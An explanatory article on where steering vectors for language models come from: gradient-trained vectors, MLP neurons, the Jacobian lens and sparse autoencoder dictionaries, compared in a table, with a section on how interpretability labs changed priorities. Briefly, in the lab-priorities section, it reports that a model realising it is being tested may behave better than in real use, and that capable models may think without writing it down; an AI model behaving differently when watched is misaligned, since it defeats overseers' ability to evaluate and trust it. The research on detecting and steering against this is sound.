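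### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Someone who has examples of the wanted behaviour can let an optimiser search for the direction. The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the vector v. In outline, it minimises

loss = −log p_v(response | request) + λ · KL(p_v, p)

Here p stands for the unsteered model's probabilities and p_v for the probabilities with the vector added. The first term falls as the steered model becomes more likely to write the example responses. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the steered predictions have moved from the unsteered ones, so it discourages changes that the examples don't call for. Hewitt trained his vectors with an objective of this kind. One of his examples pairs a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop with a negative reply.

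Unlike a sparse autoencoder's loss, this loss depends on the words the model writes, so it reflects what the later layers do with the vector.

Hewitt claims that such vectors steer better than difference-in-means vectors, citing two earlier papers and his own *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. In the title, the form is the kind of edit, such as adding one vector, and the estimator is the procedure that chooses the vector's numbers. AxBench shows how much the estimator matters, because the best and worst fixed vectors in its tests were both trained by gradient descent.

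Training alone therefore doesn't guarantee good steering, which also depends heavily on the settings and can depend on the choice of examples. GPT-6 Astra steered a small model out of repetitive loops using a direction built from short made-up passages with and without repetition. Zhi Wang and colleagues found that this worked substantially better than using the model's real answers.

A steering vector optimised on a single example can change refusal and other behaviours on many new inputs. But a trained vector may fit its examples too narrowly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a vector of 2,048 numbers trained on 48,000 examples to make a language model reproduce the outputs of a small random network. It worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when the researchers added 0.5 to every number in the input. A student model trained on another model's outputs performed better under the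 same change. This arithmetic task is very different from steering tone or subject matter, but the failure is a good reason to test a trained vector on requests unlike its examples.

The other drawback is that the vector has no label. The examples used to build it show its intended effect, but it may encode something different, as with the film-review material in He's sentiment vector.

### The model's own neurons

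Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, made up of thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the activation, computes one number a, and adds

a · w

to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder feature has the same form, with w in place of the decoder direction. So every model comes with a dictionary of sorts, which nobody has to train. In Qwen3-8B it has 442,368 entries, 12,288 for each of 36 layers.

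A single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, but its usefulness for steering depends on the vector it writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

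They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so adding it at a layer other than its own would probably still work. A dictionary, in contrast, is trained for one layer.

The "John" neuron also shows how this can go wrong. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. Its activation is negative in the contexts where it matters, so it adds −w, and steering with +w would push the model away from "John".

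Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as practical tools in several open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate each one most, its automatic description, and the words its output vector promotes. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The main advantage of using neurons is therefore that it requires no dictionary or labelled examples.

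That assumes someone can find the right neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance. The team, at Goodfire, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These tests measure how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, which for features is a poor guide to steering.

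Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these halves have one main function. He adds that the figure depends on how one handles weak activations and what counts as one function.

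Even if most neurons are easy to describe, a model uses many at once. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's experts, the parts of a layer that handle only some tokens, and prediction loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

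Steering with a single neuron may still work, because a high strength can make up for the neuron's normally small contribution. Narrow behaviours may also depend on relatively few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. A broad behaviour such as politeness may need more, and choosing the neurons raises the same problems as building a vector from several features.

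*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an unsigned website by Neuron Persona Library, gives an idea of what single neurons do when pushed hard. It covers every neuron in the model, each pushed up and then down while the model answered "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%), the answer was someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus when one neuron was turned up.

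The test used one prompt, and a language model sorted the replies with no human check. The smallest pushes were 1.25 times the typical activation length. If a push that size were perpendicular to the original activation, the cosine between the activations before and after the push would be only about 0.62. Random vectors of the same length might also produce some odd identities, so the count isn't a reliable measure of how many neurons represent a persona.

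### Directions from the Jacobian lens

Someone who wants a model to use a particular word more often can use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to work backwards from the word to a steering direction. Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 with the research summarised in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here, it records how much each number in the final activation changes when someone slightly raises each number at an earlier layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets out how to get from there to a direction:

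1. Compute the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the last one, for many prompts and token positions.
2. Average the results into a single matrix, J.
3. Multiply by W_U, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token.

The product, W_U J, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "boat" is the direction that, on average, does most to make the model write "boat", immediately or later in the text.

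The J-lens includes the average effect of the later layers, which the logit lens skips. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the later layers add three times the second number to the first. If the score for "boat" is twice the first number of the final activation, then raising the first number by 1 before those layers raises the score by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 6. The J-lens vector is therefore (2, 6), while the logit lens gives (2, 0) and misses the larger effect of the second number.

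The average can hide differences between contexts. If the later layers added six times the second number in half of all texts and nothing in the rest, the J-lens vector would still be (2, 6), but it would steer much better in some texts than in others.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports the broadest test of steering with these vectors, covering 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers added the vectors for 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each model and checked whether each word became the most likely of 1,500 candidates. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the words did. In Qwen3-8B, only 52% did, but this rose to 98.7% when the researchers steered about three quarters of the way through.

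Side effects on other words were also fairly predictable. A word tended to become more likely if its J-lens vector overlapped with the one added. The predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. A user could therefore get a rough list of the words a vector will promote before generating any text.

Making one word likely is much easier than writing a good paragraph on a subject, and the test didn't measure fluency or relevance. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) tried the harder task in a small experiment, building vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to each behaviour. They worked very well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals. They were unreliable for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, and made the model prone to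 hallucination. He tested only one small model, but the pattern is what one would expect from a method whose basic unit is a token.

The lens is still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their new version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original lens did. They describe the work as preliminary, and it concerns reading activations, so its effect on steering still needs to be tested.

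Perhaps the J-lens's most useful property is that it can describe vectors from any source. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages* approximates a direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors and lists the tokens whose vectors match it best and worst. A similar check on a gradient-trained vector would show roughly which words it promotes and suppresses. This removes part of the sparse autoencoder's advantage, since people can learn something about a vector's contents even if it didn't come from a dictionary.

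### Comparing the sources

| Source | Labelled examples needed | Work before steering | Evidence on steering | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | None | Train or download a dictionary for the layer, then test candidates | Weak if chosen by label, much better after selection | Label, activating passages, promoted tokens |
| Difference-in-means | From about 20 texts to many hundreds | Average the activations | Better than a labelled feature on AxBench, but uneven between prompts | The examples |
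| Gradient descent | Often dozens or hundreds, sometimes one | Train a vector for each behaviour | Best of the fixed vectors when well tuned | The examples, plus a J-lens readout |
| Neuron output | None | Search existing descriptions and check the sign | About as good as trained methods for Shone and Dunlap | Description, activating passages, J-lens readout |
| J-lens | None, only a few words | Compute or download the lens for the layer | Reliable for single words, poor for complex behaviours in a small test | The words used to build it |

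Gradient descent produces better steering directions than a sparse autoencoder when good examples are available, and a language model can now easily write them for most subjects. A shortage of labelled data is therefore a weak reason to use a sparse autoencoder if a person can describe the behaviour in a sentence. In that case, prompting should be the first thing to try, since the same description can go in a prompt.

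Examples are harder to produce when the behaviour depends on real conversations, or when a language model imitates it poorly. Marks thought a similar difficulty had helped features succeed at Benchify. Steering with either neurons or features avoids this problem. Neurons are easier to try if descriptions of the model's neurons already exist, while features are easier if somebody has published a good dictionary but no neuron descriptions.

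Compute rarely determines which source of directions to use for steering a single behaviour. A dictionary like Benchify's takes far more computing than one vector, but a company can still afford it. For a very large model, the cost of training a new dictionary could be an obstacle, and steering with neurons avoids that cost.

### How laboratories' priorities have moved

The two laboratories that did most to popularise sparse autoencoders have both changed direction. Their announcements cover topics other than feature steering, though they can easily be mistaken for verdicts on it.

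In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries, published a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team was disappointed by the results on practical tasks and gave this research a lower priority, but one team's decision about how to spend its time doesn't imply that features are useless for every task.

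Around the start of December 2025, the team explained its wider change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only after these have failed. It doesn't say there that the steering vectors should come from a dictionary.

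The post's main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic's researchers steered against that awareness. Nanda (2025) used the same case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple activation steering had been more effective than complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the worry that capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. These reasons support monitoring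 and investigation, but they don't settle whether features make good steering vectors.

Anthropic also continued to work on features in 2026. The May issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study by Goel, Kauvar and Turner on using features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which features will steer it. In a June post in the same series, Der, Kamath and Thompson described a new kind of sparse autoencoder that averages over turns of a conversation, and called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

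### When a dictionary is worth having

Every method that starts from examples or words can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal features nobody anticipated. Suppose a company's assistant has started to annoy customers and nobody can say why. A researcher can run its replies through a dictionary and list the features that are unusually active compared with older replies. The list might include features for legal disclaimers or addressing children. The researcher could try turning either one down, even though nobody had written training examples for it beforehand.

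The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders was always that they can find unexpected concepts without labeled examples, but other methods can now do this too. Neurons can be searched in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system trained, also without labels, to describe activations in ordinary sentences. If a description reveals an unexpected concept, someone could then collect examples of it and train a steering vector.

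What a dictionary adds to the neurons is harder to establish than it sounds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a test with two dictionaries of 262,144 features each, trained on the output of one MLP in Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. Only 4.8% of the features in one dictionary recurred in the other. The researchers then separated the features that closely matched a single neuron from the rest:

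| Features | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activity | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a neuron | 4.4% | 19.2% | 83.4% |
| All others | 95.6% | 80.8% | 1.2% |

About three quarters of the repeatable features therefore matched the model's own neurons, which are available without training a dictionary. The other 3,000 or so matched no neuron. The unmatched features accounted for most of the activity, so the dictionary captured something that single neurons don't, but it did so differently each time it was trained.

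These dictionaries were very large and covered only one MLP's output. A dictionary for the residual stream also covers the output of the attention layers and what several layers build up together, so it can include more features that no single neuron represents. The same proportions may not hold for the residual stream.

A feature dictionary can also be reused. Once it exists, the same features can supply steering vectors, detect when a subject comes up, remove noise from a small set of examples and show what another vector contains. Reuse saves more work as the number of behaviours to explore grows. A team that needs only two fixed behaviours will do better to train two vectors, but if it wants to try hundreds of possible changes to a model and will reject most of them, it can test features in seconds each and reserve training for the few that look promising.

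People can also inspect a feature before using it, by reading the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and by seeing where it is active on their own data. This could matter more than a better average score where someone has to approve the change, for example in a medical service, and would refuse a vector that nobody can describe. But a feature with a readable label can still have side effects, as the gender bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did, so it needs the same tests as any other vector.

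The two approaches work well together. A researcher can use a dictionary to identify the relevant concept, collect or generate examples of it, train a vector on those examples, and then compare the vector with the dictionary's features to see whether it has picked up anything else. If the concept is clear from the start and examples are easy to get, the first step is unnecessary and a dictionary is worth using only to check the trained vector.
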